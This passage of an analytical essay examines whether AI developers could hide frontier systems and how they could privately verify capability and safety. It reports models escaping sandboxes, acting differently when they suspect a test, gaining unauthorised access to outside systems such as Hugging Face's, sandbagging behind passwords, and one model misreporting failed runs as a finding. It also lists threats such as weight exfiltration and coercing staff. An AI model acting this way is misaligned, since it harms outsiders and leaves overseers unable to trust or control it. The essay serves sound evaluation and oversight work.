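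Other methods fill some of the gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests monitoring power grids, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and using spies, whistleblowers and interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspections of suspect sites and of building designs, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms.

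Together these checks make it hard to run a secret frontier project from hidden buildings. A site with 100,000 chips would have less than 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed deal between the United States and China, write that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare. On this view, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

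### Why computing power does not reveal ability

A leading developer could hide an advanced system in the enormous, publicly known data centres it already has, because a satellite image can't show what the chips inside are doing. A chip answering a customer's question about holiday plans can give off much the same heat as one running an AI researcher. Outsiders are in roughly the position of Congressman Engel, who could have learned what the government spent on roads and housing without learning what the plants made.

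Outsiders often don't know which AI company is using a data center. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

In principle, someone could estimate how much computing a company's public models use and treat the rest as private work. That would require knowing how many requests the models handle and how much chip time each request takes, which companies rarely publish. The total is also very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. If the factor of 1.4 applies here too, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 580,000 to 1.15 million, so an outside estimate could miss a very large research project.

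Even an exact remainder would show only how much computing the company does in private. The chips might be training a disappointing model or running thousands of copies of a system that outperforms the company's own scientists. Better methods also get more ability out of the same hardware, so a system could improve greatly without any change visible from above.

Sudden effects on the wider economy would be another clue, but Baker and colleagues note that these could come late if a developer uses its system only inside one organisation, for instance for AI research.

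### Money

A company that hides its best work still has to pay for it, but investors may fund it before it has a product. They did so for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with one intended product, a safe superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) reported that outsiders knew little else about it. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

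In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August SSI had raised $7 billion and still had no product, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested this might soon change.

Investors will fund a lab through at least two years of near silence, but SSI did have to show some of its work. IT之家 reports that Nvidia invested after a rare look at the lab's research, so at least one outside company now knows more about that research than the public does.

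The sum is also small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so $7 billion would build about 0.18 gigawatts, or 15% of Colossus 2. The comparison is rough because SSI has relied on other companies' chips, but a lab with no revenue would struggle to match the largest developers for long.

An established company can pay more easily, by selling its weaker models and spending the income on its private ones. A government could also pay. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which Wellerstein converts to roughly $30 billion in 2012 dollars, close to the $32 billion that Epoch AI gives for the Abilene site alone. Edmondson notes that Congress still leaves some CIA activities out of the published budget, although she doesn't know of anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project being hidden this way.

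Funding looks like a real obstacle to secrecy for a newcomer and a minor one for a company already selling AI to millions of people. Neither has to tell the public much, but whoever controls a large sum of money will want to know what it is being spent on.

### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

An employee might decide to warn the public. Even with legal protection against dismissal, that person would still have to be believed.

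A statement that "our AI is massively speeding up research" sounds like marketing, because AI companies and their admirers say such things all the time. Anonymous accounts that pretend to have inside knowledge make such claims even harder to believe. Pointing to huge new data centres would not make the claim more convincing, since companies have been building those in public for years. A report that a system has already harmed someone would probably be taken more seriously.

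A long delay before disclosure makes truthful insiders less credible. They have watched the system improve week by week, while the public compares their claims with the last model it could try. If research has sped up in the meantime, an accurate description will sound exaggerated.

Even when many insiders talk, the public may not learn exactly how capable a system is. More than two dozen spoke to Axios in November 2026, and readers still couldn't tell how far ahead the unreleased models were.

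A reporter might also decide not to publish. During the war, Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw a congressman who knew about the funding for the bomb talking to a journalist, and guessed from the congressman's face what he had said. Rayburn told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't. Edmondson thinks most reporters today would find it hard to hold back such a story, but she doubts many would have run one from a single source in wartime. Kokotajlo adds that if the White House were in on an AI project, it could help suppress or discredit a whistleblower.

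Documents would be more convincing than a description. Logs of a system carrying out long research projects by itself would show what it can do, and outside scientists might be able to judge from internal papers whether the methods are real. A large body of internal correspondence is harder to fake than one memo because the names, dates and technical details all have to agree. But AI tools are making forgery easier, so even a large set of documents might not be convincing unless a second person confirmed it.

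Some results can be checked without trusting anyone. If a leaked file contains a valid proof of a famous open problem, any competent mathematician or proof-checking program can confirm it. But the proof would not show whether an AI system found it, how much people helped, or whether the system is equally good at anything else. Someone independent would have to test that by giving the system new problems and watching it work, and only the developer can give them access.

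## How could a developer tell that its system is as capable as it looks?

A developer that overrates its own system may announce something it doesn't have, or rely on the system's faulty research. If the developer underrates the system, it may guard the weights no more carefully than those of an ordinary product. Five steps, taken in order, prevent most of these mistakes, and the developer can take all of them without telling the public.

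### Fix the threshold before testing

The developer should write down what result would count as success before anyone has seen a score. Otherwise it can pick whichever test makes the system look best. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A usable threshold specifies the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget, the people the system has to match and the score it needs. For a system meant to do AI research, it might read: "Graders who don't know who did the work rate the system's result as no worse than a skilled researcher's on at least 45 of 50 new tasks that each take the researcher a week." A system that scores exactly 45 could have a true success rate from about 78% to 97%, so the developer should also decide in advance what to do about a narrow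 pass.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had no such threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on that score. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted. The launch therefore left open whether Astra met the charter's definition.

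When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated the warning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its analysis of the new model.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, took the better approach of defining AGI before judging whether the model had reached it. His standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) was matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It excluded physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He judged that the model was "almost" there, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His verdict rests on his own impressions, but readers can see which standard the model missed.

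An average score can also hide a weakness in the skill a developer needs. When Astra came out, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that wanted a system to write training code, and had set its threshold on the overall index, would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering.

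### Use tasks the system cannot have seen

A system can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Suppose a system can solve 40% of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but its training data included 30 of the tasks with their solutions. It would get those 30 right from memory and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58%.

Searching the training data for exact copies of test answers misses paraphrases and translations, which also help the model. It is safer to write new tasks after collecting the training data and to keep them secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports record scores only on tasks it has not published. It keeps one set fully private, while a "semi-private" set has a slightly higher risk of leaking because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

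Test tasks can also leak within a secret project. If staff paste them into the internal model to discuss them, and the company trains the next model on those conversations, the tasks are no longer new. The team that writes the tests would need to keep them on machines that the training software can't read. It can also check for memorisation by comparing the system's scores on old public tasks with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty. People have to establish that the difficulty is the same. For the second version of its test, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

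An unsolved problem is the safest choice, because no training text contains the answer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions among the year's advances a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Claude can't have memorized that proof, but the proof is evidence only about mathematics. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still testing Astra internally, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accused people who drew sweeping conclusions from its achievements of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

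### Draw out the full ability

Fixed thresholds and tasks the system has not seen keep a developer from overrating it. Elicitation, which in its simplest form means letting the system try again, guards against underrating it.

If a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

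A system that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A test with one attempt per task would record a failure 98% of the time.

| Attempts | Success rate of 2% per attempt | Success rate of 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

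A small test can miss such an ability. If the system got one attempt at each of 30 tasks like this, the developer would have a 55% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the ability was missing. That would be a serious mistake with hacking, for example, where an attacker can fail hundreds of times and needs to get in only once.

The formula can also give too high a figure, because attempts are often not independent. A system that misunderstands a task may fail it in the same way every time. A system that always solves 2 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 98 also averages 2%, but with 100 attempts at each task it would still solve only those two. To find out which kind of system it has, the developer needs to run many attempts at every task and record the results for each task separately.

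Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when a program can check a proof or when a break-in either works or doesn't, but hard when the answer is a research plan. Suppose a reviewer approves every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If two out of 100 attempts are good, the reviewer would approve about seven, and about five of those would be bad.

Repeated attempts are only one part of elicitation. A model that fails on purpose could defeat the whole effort, so hidden ability is also a safety problem.

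### ARC-AGI-3 in two setups

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it in few moves. People can solve every game. The news site The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Because the score depends on efficiency, someone can finish games and still score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

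OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on puzzle games. The low score was largely due to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

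OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes company-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

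ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. Faisal gives the most recent ones:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to score 100%. In the standard setup, though, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

A developer that chose worse settings would have underestimated the system even more. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model thinks. At low effort, it scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. The adapted run also cost less, about $21,000 compared with $38,000. A company that had tried only the low-effort standard run could have concluded that one of the strongest systems in the world was poor at solving puzzles.

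The adapted score is the better guide for a company that wants to know what its private system could do, since its engineers would use those settings. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, deciding for itself what to write down.

Elicitation can overstate a system's ability if the testers build the solution into the software. ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a third setup, and Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and a program to predict moving guards. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A developer can limit this problem by finishing its harness before the test team shows it any of the tasks.

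A score of 100% also has a drawback, because a test can't measure ability above its maximum. The score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat these games, which have fixed rules and clear endings that real work often lacks. The human baseline comes from people whom ARC Prize did not select for any skill. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on release day, Marcus (2026) called Astra a genuine advance, but said the key question was how robust its ability is and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

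### Compare it with skilled people on real work

A developer that wants to replace its researchers needs to know whether the system can do their work to the required standard. A test designed to be easy to grade may miss much of what makes the work hard.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, built such a test from its own staff's work. The test began when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his work and the AI failed at every task. Epoch AI argued that this kind of test, which measures how well AI does tasks that people regularly do at work and is repeated as the models improve, was underrated.

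In October 2026, Epoch AI expanded its test to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Graders then checked the work against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

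Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so its report contained a false result, however well written the rest was.

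*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which again tested six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

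Epoch AI's test is small and covers the work of one employer with high standards. It also leaves out work that AI already does well. Hong and her colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated. The result is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee staff-level work, but it can't show what share of a researcher's week a system could take over.

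The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks made with 14 specialist firms in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where the strongest models should be most valuable. A secret developer would need to choose its own tasks, and if it cares about an intelligence explosion, it should test AI research first.

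An average score can also hide how much work a system can finish. An average of 65% could mean that the system does 65% of the tasks perfectly and fails the others completely, in which case it could take over most of the work, or that it meets 65% of the requirements on every task and finishes none. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, avoids this ambiguity. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and that the score is the share of projects where the AI did at least as well.

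Even tests that professionals write can differ from real work. Epoch AI examined one set of banking, consulting and law tasks whose makers had used language models to make them harder, and found it unclear how well they represented the actual jobs. A company testing a private system has an advantage because it can use its own researchers' current tasks. It can give the same task to the system and to an employee, remove the names, and ask a third person which result is better.

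### Have a separate team repeat the result

Developers want their system to work, and they may not notice a mistake in their tests. A task might contain its own answer in a forgotten file, or the grading program might accept an empty page. Such faults are fairly common even in published tests. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

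A second team should therefore start from the written threshold, create new tasks and write its own testing software, because reusing the builders' software would repeat their errors. The team should not know the builders' score, since people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. It also should not let the system under test do the grading, because Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

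The developer also has to decide how independent the second team is. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof in Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased at the time. The physicists had not written the proof, but the company that appointed them had the most to gain from it.

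Each additional tester is another person who could leak the secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per month, adding a second team of 20 to the 50 who already know lowers the chance that the secret lasts six months from 74% to 66%. This seems a modest risk to take to avoid a false announcement, or to discover that the system is far stronger than its builders thought.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

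OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let outsiders settle whether a system was AGI, because money depended on the answer. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profits, but a system that its developer keeps for research may never earn any.

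On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified that it had. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and would now include models built after AGI.

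The panel would have separated the people who claimed success from the people who confirmed it. But the announcement didn't name the experts, explain who would choose them or set out a test. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the panel would have had to argue about the meaning of AGI while billions of dollars depended on its answer. It also would have acted only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so it could not have exposed a system that OpenAI kept quiet about.

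The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. In April they amended the contract again so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence would run until 2032. The announcement did not mention the panel, but under the new terms the panel's verdict would no longer end these payments. OpenAI still owed Microsoft the same share when Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era that September.

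### How LIGO checked before announcing

Physicists have shown that a large team can keep a major result mostly private while it checks for mistakes. LIGO's two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. On 14 September 2015, both recorded the same brief signal, seven milliseconds apart. The collaboration of roughly 1,000 scientists announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, almost five months later.

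They spent much of that time working out how often noise could produce such a match. They kept the detectors' settings unchanged until they had 16 days of data from both. Then they shifted one detector's record in time against the other's, by more than a real wave could take to travel between the sites, so any remaining match had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts produced the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of data. They concluded that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 203,000 years. Separate groups analysed the data with different software, and the journal's referees reviewed the paper before the announcement.

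The collaboration had also practised with fake signals. During earlier runs, a few authorised people moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave, without telling their colleagues. One such signal appeared in September 2010 and seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog. They analysed it for six months and wrote a paper. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

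These drills tested whether the team could find a real signal and whether it would stay critical of an exciting one. They also gave members a reason to keep quiet, since any discovery might turn out to be an exercise. When a signal appeared in 2015, many members suspected another drill. Their leaders confirmed that it was not a drill, and investigators looked for evidence that a hacker had injected the signal. Rumours still reached Twitter within two weeks, but without the details.

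An AI developer could copy both methods. It could run its tests on an older model known to lack the ability, to learn how often they give false positives. A few managers could also run a drill in which they secretly train a weak model on the test answers, present it as a breakthrough and see whether the evaluation team notices. Researchers have already done the reverse by training models to fail unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether testers could draw out the hidden ability.

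In one respect the AI developer has an easier task than the scientists who detected a gravitational wave, because a wave passes once and a model can be run repeatedly. But an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test, and the extra training that testers use to draw out an ability alters the system they are measuring. The scientists could not affect the wave, which came from two black holes that had merged more than a billion years earlier.

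Waiting also did LIGO little harm, since its signal stayed the same during the five months of checks. But a developer would probably keep improving its system while testers checked it. If skill at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, as Jaffe and Sherburn measured for recent public models, after five months the developer's newest system would be about three times as efficient as the one its testers had finished checking.

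## How could it tell that the system is safe while nobody outside has seen it?

A developer can show that its system has an ability by watching it succeed. Safety is harder to establish because it means that certain things won't happen, even in situations nobody has tested. The developer of a private system also has to start checking early, since the system can do harm long before its release.

### Harm before release

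Many AI companies' safety policies used to centre on tests just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, compares this approach with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit a product that mainly endangers the people who buy it. METR argued that a powerful AI system can endanger the public in three ways while it is still inside the company.

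Thieves can steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. This danger begins as soon as the weights exist. Withdrawing the product or telling staff to stop using the model does not remove the danger, because the stored weights are still worth stealing. Employees can misuse the system, and some may have a version that never refuses a request. The system may also pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR's examples are sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training.

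The argument is hard to dispute for theft and insider misuse, because a test can't prevent a theft that happened months earlier. The risk of systems misbehaving on their own was more speculative when METR wrote, but an incident in July 2026 has since made it much less speculative. METR wanted companies to start testing earlier and to keep their pre-release tests, which can still catch ways for customers to misuse a model.

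### When to test

METR's argument implies checks at four points.

| Point | What the developer needs to find out | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How capable will the model be, and could we protect its weights? | Theft |
| During training | Is the model learning to cheat or to ignore its limits? | Misbehaviour in training and in later tests |
| Before wide internal use | What could an employee, or the model itself, do with access to our network? | Insider misuse and sabotage |
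| Before release | What could customers do with it? | Misuse by the public |

Before training, the developer has no model to test, so it has to forecast the model's abilities from smaller models and past trends. METR recommends that companies avoid building a model that their safeguards can't handle. The forecast may be wrong, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

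During training, the developer can test saved copies of the model and watch how it solves its practice tasks. METR's minimum demand is that developers test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. Anthropic has such a step, which lasted 24 hours for Mythos Preview. That is enough time to run automated tests, but probably not to study unexpected results carefully.

A company that tests only before release may never test a model it doesn't plan to sell. This matters more as companies keep stronger models for themselves.

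A test result also applies only to the version tested. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them when Anthropic released the model on 9 November. If a developer keeps training during such a gap, it has to repeat at least some of the tests.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case has to begin with a claim about a specific use, because "the model is safe" is too vague to check. A better claim is "Three hundred researchers can use the model to write code on our research network, while a second model checks its actions." The developer then lists the serious harms this use could lead to and explains why each is unlikely, either because the system can't cause the harm, because it wouldn't try to, or because the safeguards would stop it.

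Inability to cause harm is the easiest of these explanations to test, provided that the testers have drawn out the system's full ability. But it is also the one most likely to stop being true of an advanced system. Once it does, the developer has to rely on the system's behaviour and safeguards.

Anthropic's August report contains a real example, an argument about misalignment that covers both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that its list of threats is good enough.

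Anthropic's most important claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company has failed to notice. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It considers them "likely" to prevent one when it knows about the misalignment.

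A developer can't treat its layers of protection as independent. A system that has hidden its aims from every test would probably also be good at getting past safeguards, so it makes sense to rate the safeguards lower against that kind of model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a system is severely misaligned without anyone knowing. If the safeguards fail against it 5% of the time, as they do against an ordinary misbehaving model, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. If they fail 30% of the time, the chance is 0.6%.

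Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. A model may well find gaps in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence against hidden misalignment, since the reviewer could have the same problem.

### Clean tests and rare failures

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. Such a record can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of a clean record over *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

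upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

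The true rate may be far lower, or zero. How much the uncertainty matters depends on the failure, since a company could tolerate 30,000 bad recipes but not 30,000 break-ins.

A private system is used less, so it has fewer chances to fail. Over 100,000 internal tasks, the same clean record is consistent with at most 30 failures. But a system that does AI research in thousands of copies would get through 100,000 tasks quickly, and it may have access to things inside the company that no customer could reach.

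Failure rates also depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one for every 47,000 records. A developer that ran 10,000 tests of this kind would have only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one such incident. Anthropic later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because it includes many tasks in which this kind of failure was much less likely.

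### When the model suspects a test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that real use resembles the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. Invented company names, a nearly empty inbox or an oddly convenient chance to cheat can all reveal a test. If the model behaves better when it detects one, the developer learns only how it behaves when tested.

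Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a fraction *a* of the trials. Only the remaining trials reveal anything about how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, so the bound becomes

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *a*))

When *a* is 96%, 10,000 trials without a failure count as only 400. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, which would allow up to 750,000 failures in 100 million uses.

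The 96% comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and even if it does, it may not act differently. The 750,000 is therefore a pessimistic bound rather than an estimate.

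A model can also behave worse when it suspects that it is being tested. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model may attack real computers if it believes they are part of an exercise.

A developer therefore needs to measure how a system's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested, and in which direction. The developer can run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and compare the results. It can also build tests from records of real work, which are harder for the system to recognise as tests. But a private system has done real work only for the company's own staff, so tests built from those records are a poor guide to how it would behave with millions of strangers.

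### The rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's release on 9 November. The company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The news site Help Net Security reported some of the test figures behind the rating. Anthropic had put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to see whether it would stay inside. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

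Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" until August. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it explained that it had raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. The rating therefore depends on how much the developer trusts its own evidence, as well as on how the model behaves.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. To find suspicion that a model did not voice, the company had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states go through each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,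 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of what this does to the model's behaviour. Readers know that awareness affected many choices, but not whether it made them better or worse, or by how much.

The missing estimate affects how to interpret the most encouraging result, the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 is as prone to leaving the sandbox as Mythos 5, but never leaves when it suspects a test. If it suspected 43% of the tests, it would still have left in about 22% of scenarios, so suspicion could explain only part of the drop. If it suspected 96%, it would have left in about 1.6%, and suspicion could explain the whole drop. The three percentages come from different sets of tests, so this calculation can't settle how much suspicion contributed. Opus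 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox with less awareness in the audit, which is some reason to think much of the improvement is real.

### A private test that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model in a supposedly isolated test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some of its internal datasets and to several of its services' credentials. It had not agreed to take part in the test and had no way of knowing the model existed.

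OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models were capable of. Such a test shows a developer how dangerous a model could be, but it is also one of the most dangerous ways to use it. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

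The choice of tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the AI agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, and because they shared discoveries, their runs were not the independent trials that the 3/*n* formula requires.

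OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the model. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they should have left alone, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. A check during training could have caught this habit, but a pre-release check would have come too late, and might never have happened because OpenAI did not intend to release the model.

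### What OpenAI knew and when the public heard

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents reach the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident, make repairs and let tests resume | Nothing |
| 11 July | Nobody notices that the models have entered Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
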